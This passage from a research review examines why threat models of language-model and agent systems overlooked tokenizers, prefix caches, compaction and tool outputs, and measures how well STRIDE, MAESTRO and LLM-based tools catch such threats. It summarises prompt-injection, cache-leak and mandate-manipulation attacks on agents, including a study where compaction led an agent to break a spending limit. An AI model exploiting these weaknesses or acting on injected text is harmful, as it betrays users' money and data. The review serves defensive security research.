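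The dates of the nine stages give this explanation some support. Weight compression is the only stage that changes the model itself, and researchers demonstrated attacks on it well before it was popular. Tool outputs are evidence against the explanation, because they lie outside the model and the warning about them still came early. The 2019 paper on image scaling, one of the 88, is also evidence against it, because the attack targeted preprocessing.

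### Engineers took the stages for neutral plumbing

Schwarz's *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) makes the most direct case for this explanation. Engineers learned their security habits on software that executes its code exactly as written, whereas a language model acts on what it infers from everything in its input. According to Schwarz, developers commonly assume that the output of a specialized module, such as text read from an image, is neutral and can be treated much like a user's prompt. Schwarz calls the result "trust inheritance", in which each stage accepts the previous stage's output without checking it, so a fault in one can spread to the next. A cache can delay the effect, because stored content may be reused later without anyone evaluating it again.

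Schwarz sorted 41 risks by mechanism and tested most of them on a few models over three weeks in 2025, using only text and observing the models from outside. These tests can show that a model acts on unverified text, but not what engineers believed when they built the stages. Schwarz, who works alone, makes a claim about those beliefs without a survey to support it.

Interviews at 28 organizations give better evidence of what practitioners believed. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at each organization for *Adversarial Machine Learning*. Many of the security analysts expected toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to have been tested against attacks on machine learning, perhaps because they assumed that large companies test their libraries. One organization that rented machine learning as a service expected the provider to make it robust. Kumar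 and colleagues also showed the organizations a list of 11 attacks and asked which would affect them most. Ten chose poisoning. None chose an attack on the machine learning supply chain or on software dependencies, but each could name only one attack, so some may still have worried about these.

People have a documented history of trusting parts they did not build. It is harder to call this a mistake, since no company can retest every library it uses. The record is also about whole toolkits and services, so applying it to tokenizers or summarizers requires a further inference.

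The usual remedy is to add attacks on the model, such as prompt injection, to an ordinary threat model, but this may leave the same gap. Travers (2024) criticized the practice in *Holistic ML Threat Models*, a conference talk for Trail of Bits. The Trail of Bits summary of the talk calls the practice "common but misguided" because it disconnects the model from the system around it and from safety and privacy requirements. This approach could miss a shared prefix cache, for example, because a reviewer of the ordinary software would see storage inside the company's own network, and a reviewer of the model would see something that never changes an answer.

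Microsoft's 2019 guidance is an example of the practice, since Marshall and colleagues wrote it to supplement the company's existing threat modeling. It missed caches but came close to describing tool calls, so adding to an ordinary threat model does not always fail. Trail of Bits also sells the alternative, but others have made related complaints. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, write that AI infrastructure brings attack surfaces that traditional assessments "often overlook". *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) objects that existing frameworks analyze individual attacks in particular products, and proposes starting from a system's assets instead.

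### Security was nobody's job

Companies built caches and compressors to save time and money, and the engineers who built them may not have been told to think about attackers. Kumar and colleagues' interviews with 28 organizations fit that account. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it and only five had working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools. One analyst, busy with fraudulent emails and malware, said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

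Later studies found much the same. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a study of 72 participants by Boenisch and colleagues, who concluded that awareness of security threats was low because functionality came first. In the 15 interviews behind *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), people in 13 mentioned some kind of defense, but only eight mentioned one specific to machine learning. Developers had often built these defenses into the pipeline without thinking of them as security measures. Such a team might leave a stage out of its threat model even after protecting it for years.

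None of these studies asked the people who built prefix caches or prompt compressors why their threat models left these stages out. Some of those people clearly considered who could see what, since a few providers in the 2024 audit kept unrelated customers' caches separate. OpenAI did this for its chat model but not for its embedding model, so having a security department did not guarantee that a provider would separate all its caches.

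### The diagrams were too coarse

Teams that use a diagram to look for threats tend to miss whatever is not on it. The Berryville diagram had no box for a cache, and a recent example from industry has the same limitation. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three threat-modeling methods designed for AI to a small company's system, which reads customers' emails and writes market reports. Their diagram has 46 elements: 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties. They examined four processes that involve AI, such as reading PDF attachments and writing reports, along with the data flowing in and out. None of the four is a tokenizer, a cache or a compressor.

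The team had practical reasons to leave these stages out. Three of the processes in the diagram use a language model. Splitting each one into a tokenizer, a cache, the model and the step that turns its output back into text would replace one box with four and add at least three flows between them. The diagram would grow from 46 elements to at least 64. The company also rents its model from Microsoft's Azure service, so it could not have seen or changed most of those parts.

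More detail would not always have been enough. In a Shostack + Friends Blog review of Microsoft's documents, Shostack wrote that showing the system and the attackers' positions would have made part of the analysis clearer. But he would not expect analysts using STRIDE without special training to discover perturbation attacks, in which small changes to an input mislead a model. A tokenizer could therefore appear on the diagram and still have no useful entry in the threat model. STRIDE's information disclosure category does apply directly to a cache.

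### Changing systems, separate fields and famous targets

The other three explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is thinner.

A review can be correct when a team makes it and wrong a year later because the system has changed. Hardy's compiler, for example, became dangerous when engineers gave it a new permission. Language-model products also change quickly. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the policies under which 264 AI vendors accept reports of security flaws, and found 205 AI-related changes at 46 of them between 2018 and 2025. More than half of the changes concerned which products or flaws a researcher could report. Companies were evidently adjusting the rules as their products changed, but these figures don't show that an earlier review had cleared a stage that later became dangerous. The explanation also doesn't apply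 to tokenizers, which were part of language models from the start.

The idea that separate fields failed to read one another's work rests mainly on repeated claims to be first on tokenizer attacks, which spam researchers had listed long before. Trail of Bits' *AI/ML Security and Safety*, a page advertising the company's services, comes closest to stating the idea directly when it says threat models "routinely fall apart" where disciplines meet. The best evidence against the idea is that the timing leak in prefix caches was recognized quickly, which suggests that people working on language models already knew about older caches. Counting how often early papers on tokenizers and retrieval cite the spam literature would be an easy way to test this explanation.

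Incentives could have kept researchers away from unfamiliar components. An attack on ChatGPT brings more attention than one on an obscure library, and possibly more money. Piao and colleagues found that 48% of model providers mentioned AI flaws in their reporting policies, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. Only 33 programs published rewards for such flaws, and nine of those paid more for them than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity. These incentives may explain why attacks appear after a product becomes famous, although a preference for popular targets would also skew the published record. They do not explain why researchers who chose famous products found attacks on one stage before another. Attacks on famous products have often exposed a neglected stage, as image-scaling attacks did at Google.

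### Did they know and accept the risk?

Some teams may have seen the risk and accepted it, although these explanations mostly assume they missed it. Any failure would then have been one of priorities. OpenAI released plugins after a public warning and after its own testers had found similar problems, so at least one company almost certainly knew about the risk from tool outputs.

Accepting a risk can be sensible. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how a company might decide. It estimates how likely an attack is from what the attacker would gain and spend, combines that with the likely damage, and compares the result with the cost of a defense. In its simplest form, a defense is worth buying if

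p × L > C

where p is the chance of an attack in a year, L is the loss it would cause and C is the yearly cost of the defense. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that a leak from its shared cache will cost it $200,000. The expected loss is $2,000, so it would not spend $30,000 a year on separate caches. If the leak could cost $5 million, the expected loss would be $50,000 and separate caches would be worth it. (These numbers are invented.) The company's calculation may leave out harm to its customers, so a risk that is acceptable to the company may not be acceptable to the people whose prompts are in the cache.

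Some security teams have said that they reason this way. In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said of inputs designed to fool a model that many more common attacks already got past detection, and asked, "why prioritize this one?" Raff, Benaroch and Farris add in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that current defenses against such inputs are expensive and make models less accurate, and that a different design may avoid the need for them.

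Vendors give similar reasons in their policies. Piao and colleagues quote GitHub as choosing to "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off". Google excludes jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and because fully preventing them may be infeasible. OpenAI excludes some model problems because it cannot fix them directly. Piao and colleagues also note that Boucher and colleagues got little response when they reported their text-encoding attack, and that most providers did not fix it at the time. Those providers had been told about the attack, so lack of foresight does not explain why they left it unfixed.

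The policies often lag behind research. The first academic attack that extracted a model appeared in 2016, but no vendor said it would accept reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Piao and colleagues warn that this delay is "not necessarily an oversight", because a vendor may have accepted the reports under older rules or dealt with the problem internally. That is fair, but a company that calls a risk acceptable after others have publicized it may also never have considered it during design. Most of the exclusions also concern jailbreaks and harmful or false output, not caches or compressors.

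One survey result from Grosse and colleagues favors the accepted-risk view. If ignorance were the main problem, respondents who knew more about AI security should have restricted access to their systems more tightly. Grosse and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between that knowledge and access to the training data, the model or its outputs. They suggest that business models or the type of application may matter more, and conclude that regulation is needed. However, they set a strict significance threshold because they ran 56 tests, so they could have missed a modest effect. A respondent who understood the risk also may not have been the person who set the access rules.

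There is also direct evidence that some teams did not know about these risks. One organization told Kumar and colleagues that attacks on its models were an "unknown unknown", which suggests it had not weighed them. In 2026 Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues showed seven developers at the small company what the three methods had found. One developer called prompt injection, which had been publicly named more than three years earlier, "a real eye-opener" and said of leaks through cloud services, "honestly we wouldn't have caught that on our own". The survey was small, and the developers read a report without trying the methods themselves, but it shows that a team can overlook a risk long after the field has recognized it.

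The reason probably differs by stage. Companies knew about attacks through tool outputs and released the products anyway. Tokenizers and compaction look more like oversights. Even specialists in attacking models trusted the tokenizer until 2025, and before 2026 nobody seems to have measured how often compaction removes a rule. The evidence on caches is mixed. Some providers made changes after the 2024 audit, which suggests they had not thought the risk through, but vLLM's developers made separation optional after learning of the leak, which looks like a deliberate trade-off.

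### What evidence would separate the two

Evidence from before a product's release would be the most useful, since almost any company can explain its decision afterward.

| Evidence | If the team overlooked the risk | If the team accepted the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design review from before release | No entry for the stage | An entry with a reason and the name of whoever approved it |
| Safeguards at release | None aimed at this risk | Perhaps a limit, a warning or monitoring |
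| First reply to an outside report | Questions about how the attack works | A reference to the earlier decision |
| Reaction to a similar attack elsewhere | A first check of the team's own system | A new look at the earlier estimate |

Only the first row could come close to settling a case. A quick fix after an outside report, for example, fits both accounts, because publicity can make a risk more damaging to leave unfixed. Even a design review can be misleading if the team discussed the risk without recording it.

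Companies rarely release these reviews. Kohnfelder and Shostack argue in *Publish Your Threat Models!* that they should, and that the benefits far outweigh the dangers. A dated public threat model would let outsiders check whether the company had listed a cache or a summarizer before anyone attacked it. But companies that expected to publish might leave out the risks they were most embarrassed to accept, and those omissions would then look like oversights. Companies might be more candid in private reviews that an independent researcher could read later, under an agreement not to name the company.

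## How many threats do structured methods find when they are measured?

A published threat model would show which threats a team listed but not which ones it missed. Counting the missed threats requires a second list for comparison. Researchers have made such comparisons for STRIDE since 2015, mostly with students. In August 2026, one group compared STRIDE with MAESTRO, a newer framework for systems of AI agents, on a payment system not yet fully deployed in public.

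### From a diagram to a list of threats

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) describes four steps in a STRIDE session. First, analysts draw a data-flow diagram. Second, they match its elements to the six threat types. They also write down their assumptions, such as whether the system encrypts its connections. Third, they search for concrete threats using "threat trees", which break a general type, such as tampering with a data flow, into specific examples. They use their assumptions to decide which branches to ignore. Finally, they document each threat, often as a short story of how someone might misuse the system and what could prevent it.

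The work grows quickly with the diagram. One team in the 2015 study drew a small diagram with two processes (six threat types each), one data store (three), one outside party (two) and six data flows (three each). That gives

2 × 6 + 1 × 3 + 1 × 2 + 6 × 3 = 35

pairs of element and threat type, and each pair leads to a tree with several branches. A full analysis of every element would have produced 214 threats per diagram on average. Analysts therefore use a shortcut called reduction, in which they describe a threat once for all elements of the same kind. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a different method, counts this explosion of threats among STRIDE's known weaknesses, along with its dependence on a good diagram and its lack of any ranking by risk.

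These steps belong to the variant called STRIDE per element. In STRIDE per interaction, analysts go through pairs of connected elements instead, such as a sensor that sends data to a gateway.

### Precision and recall

A list of threats can include wrong ones or leave out real ones. Researchers call correct threats true positives (TP), incorrect threats false positives (FP) and overlooked threats false negatives (FN). Two ratios follow:

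precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

One team in the 2015 study reported 18 correct threats and 3 incorrect ones, and overlooked 44. Its precision was 0.86 (18/21) and its recall was 0.29 (18/62). A manager who read only the team's report would have found six out of seven threats correct and had no way to tell that the team had missed most of the threats.

To calculate recall, someone has to decide what a complete list of threats would contain. Scandariato and his colleagues used STRIDE's own threat trees. Two of them picked out the branches that applied to the system, and each branch that a team failed to illustrate counted as overlooked. Missing an attack that no tree covered would therefore not have lowered a team's recall.

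### What students found

The 57 participants in the 2015 study were final-year master's students in computer science. They worked in teams on a system for publishing digital newspapers, which had about 50 pages of documentation. Ten teams took part in the first two years. In the third year, four more teams added login and access controls to the system and analyzed that version.

Among the first ten teams, the best found 53 of 55 threats and the worst found 8 of 60. Average recall was 0.36, and it would have been 0.29 without the best team. The teams spent about 25 hours each, but those that spent longer did not find more. They overlooked denial-of-service threats most often, and reported about as many wrong repudiation threats as correct ones. They rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues think the teams did not realize how much they had missed.

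The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the students would have done worse without STRIDE, though there is a hint that they would have. Before their STRIDE analysis, the third-year teams assumed that some kind of login existed. Afterward, they wrote requirements for strong passwords, secure transmission and sessions that expire. But by then they had also spent much more time on the system.

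*Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) reports a controlled experiment with 110 students in 27 teams. Each team was randomly assigned either STRIDE per element or STRIDE per interaction and had four hours to analyze a home-monitoring system. Recall was 0.62 for STRIDE per element and 0.49 for STRIDE per interaction, a statistically significant difference.

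The per-element teams had higher recall than the earlier students because they were measured against shorter lists of real threats. They found 14 correct threats on average, compared with 21 in the first two years of the earlier study. In 2018, an experimenter wrote a separate list for each team's diagram, and these lists averaged about 23 threats, while the 2015 list had about 60.

In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 other students analyzed the same home-monitoring system, nearly all in pairs. They had about half as much time as the students in the original experiment, and their precision was lower. One team listed 63 incorrect threats, mainly because it left out the required descriptions. Mbaka and Tuma did not measure recall, so they could not check the one significant difference that the original experiment found between the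 variants.

| Study | Participants | STRIDE variant | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scandariato and colleagues, first two years | 41 students, 10 teams | Per element | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| Scandariato and colleagues, third year | 16 students, 4 teams | Per element | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | 110 students, 27 teams | Per element | About 0.6 | 0.62 |
| | | Per interaction | About 0.6 | 0.49 |
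| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 students, 22 teams | Per element | 0.40 | Not measured |
| | | Per interaction | 0.43 | Not measured |

Professionals might do better than students, but the evidence on them is thin and addresses a different question. *Finding security threats that matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first identify the most valuable assets and then follow scenarios across the diagram. According to Tuma's preprint of the study, the 15 participants came from two automotive organizations. At each organization, two teams analyzed the same system, one with STRIDE and the other with eSTRIDE. Both methods found threats at the same rate, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. An earlier report, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), adds that the participants who left risk until last found more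 medium- and low-priority threats. Recall would not show this difference because it counts all threats equally. With only four teams, the difference may have come from the people rather than the method.

### Flaws planted on purpose

A list of threats written by experts may have gaps, so *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) used two programs made deliberately insecure for training. One is a cloud application with 7 known flaws, and the other is a banking application with 63. The researchers gave descriptions of both to Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool and to ThreMoLIA, their own tool, which uses a language model. An expert then checked which of the known flaws were covered by the threats each tool produced.

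Microsoft's tool covered 39 of the 70 flaws (56%), and ThreMoLIA covered 65 (93%). Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the bank's AI customer support, which suggests that its fixed library of threats was out of date.

The 93% is a generous figure for ThreMoLIA. It combines two sets of results for the bank, both of which drew on extra project documents. With only the diagram and its description, ThreMoLIA covered 53 of the 70 flaws (76%). Adamov and colleagues also left false positives out of their scoring, so a tool could have improved its result by listing every possible threat. Finally, developers of training programs plant known flaws, so the test is a good measure of whether a tool finds known problems in a new system, but it cannot show whether the tool would find a new kind of problem.

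*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight language models, in 52 configurations, on sorting threats to 5G phone networks into the STRIDE types. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or well enough for reliable threat modeling. The models only classified threats they were given and did not have to find any.

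### Google's payments protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, lets an AI agent shop and pay on a user's behalf. The user approves a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the agent may buy or spend. The signature exposes any later change to the mandate but does not protect what the agent read beforehand, such as product listings, tool results and messages from the seller's agent. A valid mandate can therefore authorize a purchase that the user did not want.

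Version 0.2, released in April 2026, also allows purchases while the user is away. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) analyzed it that August, when no complete public deployment existed. Most of the threat lists in the earlier sections came out after researchers had attacked products in wide use. This paper's list came out early enough for developers to act on it before wide deployment, although other researchers had already published attacks on version 0.1.

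The analysis used MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in February 2025. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers:

1. Foundation models
2. Data operations
3. Agent frameworks
4. Deployment and infrastructure
5. Evaluation and observability
6. Security and compliance
7. The agent ecosystem, meaning other agents and outside services

Analysts look for threats in each layer. Aviv and her colleagues also split a purchase into five phases. They defined five architectures because AP2 leaves many design choices to developers. The simplest has one agent for the buyer and one for the seller. The others add separate tool servers, teams of sub-agents, a marketplace or a tool server that both sides share. The researchers identified 48 threats and recorded who could carry out each one, where, with what access, to what end and in which architectures.

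#### Eight high-risk threats

To rank the threats, Aviv and colleagues used a scoring system from OWASP that combines two numbers:

score = 0.97 × (C + A) / 2

C is the threat's severity on CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws, and A measures how much the attack depends on features of agents, such as autonomy, memory and tool use. Both run from 0 to 10. The factor of 0.97 applies to attacks that people have only demonstrated. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as High.

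Misleading text that reaches the agent before signing has C = 8.3 and A = 6.5, for a score of 7.2. Reusing a signed mandate is more severe on the ordinary scale (C = 8.9), but A is only 4 in the simplest architecture, so the score is 6.3, or Medium. With several agents, the score rises to 6.7. Even a flaw with the maximum C of 10 would need an A of at least 4.5 to count as High. A "High risk" rating is therefore more likely to go to attacks that exploit features specific to agents, and a team concerned with total losses might rank the threats differently.

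Eight of the 48 threats reached the High band in at least one architecture. Aviv and her colleagues demonstrated all eight on a test system they had to build themselves. This shows that the threats are possible, but not that they will appear in other developers' systems.

#### How much did STRIDE find?

The researchers then ran STRIDE-GPT once for each architecture, and it produced 124 threat scenarios. STRIDE-GPT is a program by Matthew Adams that uses a language model to produce STRIDE threat lists. A second language model compared the scenarios with the 48 threats in the MAESTRO catalog and sorted the threats into those with a full match, a partial match or no match. A full match covered the affected part, the failure, its effect and the relevant architecture. A partial match covered the central failure and its effect but missed or generalized some detail specific to AP2.

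| Family of threats | Full | Partial | Missed | Total | Share missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic manipulation: the mandate does not reflect what the user meant | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Authority spoofing: the wrong party appears to have approved something | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 11% |
| Supply chain and trust roots: the system relies on software or services it should not trust | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
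| State binding: the transaction carried out differs from the one approved, or a mandate gets reused | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 33% |
| Accountability: the records cannot show who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 57% |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 | 33% |

Recall is (19 + 13)/48, or 66.7%, if partial matches count, and 19/48, or 39.6%, if only full matches do. Aviv and her colleagues state only the higher figure. That figure is more useful to a team that wants to know where to look, since a partial match already points to the central failure. The lower figure is more useful to a team that wants to fix the problem from the list alone, because the detail missing from a partial match may determine the fix.

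STRIDE-GPT missed the largest share of threats, 57%, in the accountability family. This is surprising because the method has a category for repudiation, though students had trouble with repudiation too. Several of these threats concern something absent, such as a record that nobody kept or a seller hidden behind a marketplace's name. A method that goes through the elements of a diagram may not draw attention to what is missing from it. The numbers are small, however, and one more match would have reduced the missed share to 43%.

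Semantic manipulation had as many misses. Aviv and her colleagues also built a scanner that looks for the catalog's threats in an AP2 system. On their own test system, it found 14 of 18 cases. The four it missed, which include misleading tool descriptions, were all semantic manipulation. This suggests that such threats are hard to catch. This family is also the closest to the retrieval and tool attacks of 2023.

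#### A yardstick with gaps

The 66.7% figure measures how far one method agrees with another, because there was no record of real attacks on AP2 deployments to check either against. Attackers may never use some of the 48 threats, in which case it matters little that STRIDE-GPT missed them. They may also use an attack that is on neither list, which the figure does not account for.

The test probably made STRIDE-GPT look worse than it is. The researchers ran it only once per architecture, and a language model's output varies between runs. In Adamov and colleagues' test, combining two sets of results raised coverage of the bank's flaws from 54 to 58. In the STRIDE-GPT test, the researchers also checked all 32 matches by hand, changing one from full to partial, but did not check the 16 misses in the same way. Two outside annotators reviewed those 16 only to decide whether each was a valid and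 separate threat, not to look for matches that the language model had overlooked.

STRIDE-GPT probably had other advantages, so its results may be better than the plain STRIDE checklist would give. It received the same description of AP2's phases and security properties that the researchers had used for their catalog, much of which an ordinary team would have had to work out for itself. According to its download page, PyPI's *STRIDE GPT*, the program also offers special support for AI agents based on OWASP's lists.

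All 124 of its scenarios matched something in the catalog, so it added no new threats. If the two searches were independent, this would suggest that the catalog is complete. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Applied to threats, if one list has a threats, another has b, and m appear on both, the estimated total is a × b / m. Here that gives 48 × 32 / 32 = 48, the number already in the catalog. But the searches were probably not independent, because two methods that start from the same description are likely to share blind spots.

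None of the catalog's 48 threats concerns a tokenizer, a prefix cache or context compaction, although researchers had publicly demonstrated problems with all three by then. The catalog does cover retrieved documents, tool outputs, tool descriptions and agents' memory, as well as a shared tool server's cache that can leak between buyer and seller. Chen had shown two months earlier that compaction can make an agent break rules such as a spending limit. AP2 can enforce a limit once it is in a signed mandate, but a summary could drop the limit before the agent drafts the mandate. The catalog's closest entry is about instructions that lose influence in a very long context.

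#### Eight raters

One person had assigned the original risk scores, so the researchers asked eight others, from universities and companies, to rate 25 of the threats. Each person rated 15 threats, for 120 ratings. The raters filled in the 11 parts of the ordinary severity scale and the ten agent-related factors, and the researchers calculated the scores. In 111 of the 120 cases (92.5%), the new score fell in the same severity band as the original.

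So the scores do not depend much on who fills in the form. But all eight raters used the same form, formula and account of each threat, so if the formula gives too little weight to ordinary flaws, they will all reproduce that error. The bands are also wide, with Medium running from 4.0 to 6.9, so two raters can disagree on several answers and still end up in the same band. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. Testing whether the ratings are accurate would require comparing them with the harm that attacks on AP2 actually cause.

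### Other methods for AI systems

Aviv and her colleagues considered comparing their catalog with two versions of STRIDE made for AI, ASTRIDE and STRIDE-AI, but could not find public materials that would let them reproduce either analysis.

*ASTRIDE*, by Bandara, Hass and colleagues (2025), adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection. Several models examine a diagram of the system's design, and another model combines their answers into one list of threats. The researchers trained the models that examine the diagram on about 1,200 computer-generated diagrams labeled with threats. Their evidence that the system works is how the models' errors changed during training, along with examples of output. On one diagram, a model named one threat before training and three afterward, but some improvement was likely because the training data had taught it to name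 threats of this kind. Bandara and colleagues write that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification", but they report neither precision nor recall and do not test a rival method.

*STRIDE-AI*, by Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), keeps the six STRIDE categories but reinterprets them. For example, tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, and elevation of privilege becomes getting around a model's safety training. (An unrelated method from 2021 has the same name.) The researchers tested it on one chatbot in a test environment, using 50 hostile prompts three times each. Attacks succeeded 80% of the time at first and 15% of the time after the researchers added two defenses. Those figures measure the defenses, and another method might have led to the same defenses. The researchers also say that STRIDE-AI correctly predicted the danger of indirect prompt injection,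 an attack that had already been public for more than three years. They acknowledge that a single test case is a major limitation.

An earlier MAESTRO case study has the same gap. For *Securing Agentic AI*, Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025) built an agent that monitors a computer network, mapped it onto MAESTRO's seven layers and confirmed two threats in practice. Replayed traffic overloaded the agent, and someone altered the log file that served as its memory. The researchers call STRIDE inadequate for such agents, but they did not run it on theirs. It might have found both threats, since it tells analysts to check for denial of service (the overload) and tampering with data stores (the altered log).

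## Could structured methods say which parts of future agent systems will be exploited?

Tests of STRIDE and MAESTRO measure how complete a list of threats is. Even a complete list does not show which parts of an agent attackers are likely to go after. The company building the agent also needs to know this, because it cannot protect every part equally well.

### Listing, ranking and predicting

Listing threats means writing down what could go wrong. Ranking them means putting them in order, usually by how likely and how harmful they seem. Predicting means saying which parts of a system attackers will exploit by a certain date, or giving a probability for each part, so that anyone can check the prediction when the date arrives.

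Most published analyses of AI systems list or rank weaknesses. For example, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define risk as a combination of likelihood, exposure and impact, but their "systems checklist", a table of weaknesses at eight stages, gives no likelihoods.

Suppose an agent has 20 components and attackers will exploit two of them in the next year. One analyst names all 20. Another names four, and one of the four is right. (The numbers are invented.)

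| | Components named | Correct | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First analyst | 20 | 2 | 100% | 10% |
| Second analyst | 4 | 1 | 50% | 25% |

The first analyst has perfect recall, but picking components at random would also give a precision of 10%, so the list doesn't tell the company where to start. The second analyst missed a target but did better than chance. Anyone who compared the two by recall alone would still prefer the first analyst's list.

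Rankings can have a similar problem. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats to machine learning and found that attackers had most often targeted testing, inference, training and data collection, which make up most of a model's life cycle. "Inference" alone could cover everything from the tokenizer to the compaction step. Also, 55 of the 93 threats came from research papers, so the ranking partly reflects what researchers like to study.

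### The record in ordinary software

Attack surface metrics, such as Howard's scores for Windows, rank whole systems and do not identify the feature that attackers will use. Later metrics counted the points where data enters or leaves a program. Theisen, Herzig and colleagues objected in *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) that counting these points took a lot of manual work and left out code deeper inside the system. An agent's cache and summarizer are in that deeper code.

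*Risk-based attack surface approximation* (Theisen, Murphy and Williams, 2017) uses crash records to estimate which code is exposed to attack. When a program crashes, the computer can record which code was running just before. If a user's actions can reach that code, an attacker's might too, so Theisen and his colleagues counted all code in these records as part of the attack surface. On Windows 8, this picked out 48.4% of the program files, which contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities. That is about twice the share expected from choosing as many files at random, but nearly half the files would still need review. The improvement over random choice was larger for the Firefox browser, where 15.8% of the source files contained 73.6% of the vulnerabilities.

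The 2015 study also tried to predict which individual Windows files had flaws. With the crash data, half of the model's warnings were right, but it found only 10% of the flawed files, up from 7% without the data.

This method would be hard to use on a new agent component because the useful crashes came from customers, who must already be using the product. Crashes from Microsoft's own testing with malformed data led to files with only 14.9% of the known vulnerabilities. Some agent failures also don't cause a crash, such as a cache that reveals another customer's prompt or a summary that drops a rule. And the study counted flaws that somebody had found, whether or not attackers used them.

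#### Predicting attacks on known flaws

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) comes closest to real prediction. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes its scores every day. Each score is the probability that someone will try to exploit a particular published flaw within the next 30 days.

Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, tested the third version. They trained it on data up to October 31, 2022, used it to score the flaws as they stood on December 1, and compared the scores with the attacks that sensors around the world recorded over the next 30 days. The table compares it with two other ways to choose which flaws to fix: selecting those with a severity score (CVSS) of at least 9.7 out of 10, and selecting those in the US government's catalog of flaws that attackers have already exploited.

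| Strategy | Share of all flaws to fix | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPSS, version 3 | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| Severity of 9.7 or more | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Government catalog | 0.5% | 53.2% | 5.9% |

A team that chose which flaws to fix using EPSS would have fixed about a quarter as many as a team that went by severity, but covered twice as many of the flaws under attack. So people can predict which flaws will be exploited, and severity is a poor substitute for that prediction.

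EPSS can predict which software flaws will be exploited because it has a lot of data to learn from. Jacobs and colleagues had 6.4 million records of attempted exploitation and 1,477 facts about each flaw, such as its age, its vendor and whether anyone had published attack code. No such data exists for a new kind of component. The first version of EPSS was simple enough for a team to score an unpublished flaw, but its developers gave that up in the second version to make it more accurate. The sensors that detect exploitation also recognize only attacks that someone has already described, and they mostly watch network traffic, so they would probably miss sentences planted in an email.

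The current version of EPSS, the fifth, came out in June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, which helps build the model, reports a score of 0.633 on data from May 4, up from 0.514 for the previous version, on a scale where guessing gets about 0.025 and a perfect model gets 1. Outsiders can't rebuild the model because FIRST doesn't share the data or the code, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes. But they can download the model's scores for any day and check them against what happened, which no one can do with a threat list.

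#### How rare is exploitation?

More than 100,000 new flaws had entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice as many as in all of 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*). Attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, according to figures from the security company VulnCheck in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). A forecast that attackers would exploit none of them would therefore be right about 98.6% of the time, but it would be useless because it would miss every flaw that attackers do exploit.

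The share of flaws that are exploited depends on what one counts. VulnCheck's ratio compares flaws newly known to be exploited with flaws newly published, so some of the exploited flaws were published earlier. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) reports that this ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, because publication grew faster than exploitation. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025 were exploited. Jacobs and colleagues got 6.4% because they counted any recorded attempt over six and a half years.

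The gap is even wider in absolute numbers. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* mentions about 12,000 flaws exploited every month, while VulnCheck added 495 to its catalog in six months. VulnCheck counts a flaw once, when evidence of exploitation first appears, while EPSS counts it again each month it comes under attack.

These rates are all for individual flaws. There seems to be no comparable rate for types of component, because nobody keeps a register that includes the components attackers have not attacked.

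### Rules that judge a design by its structure

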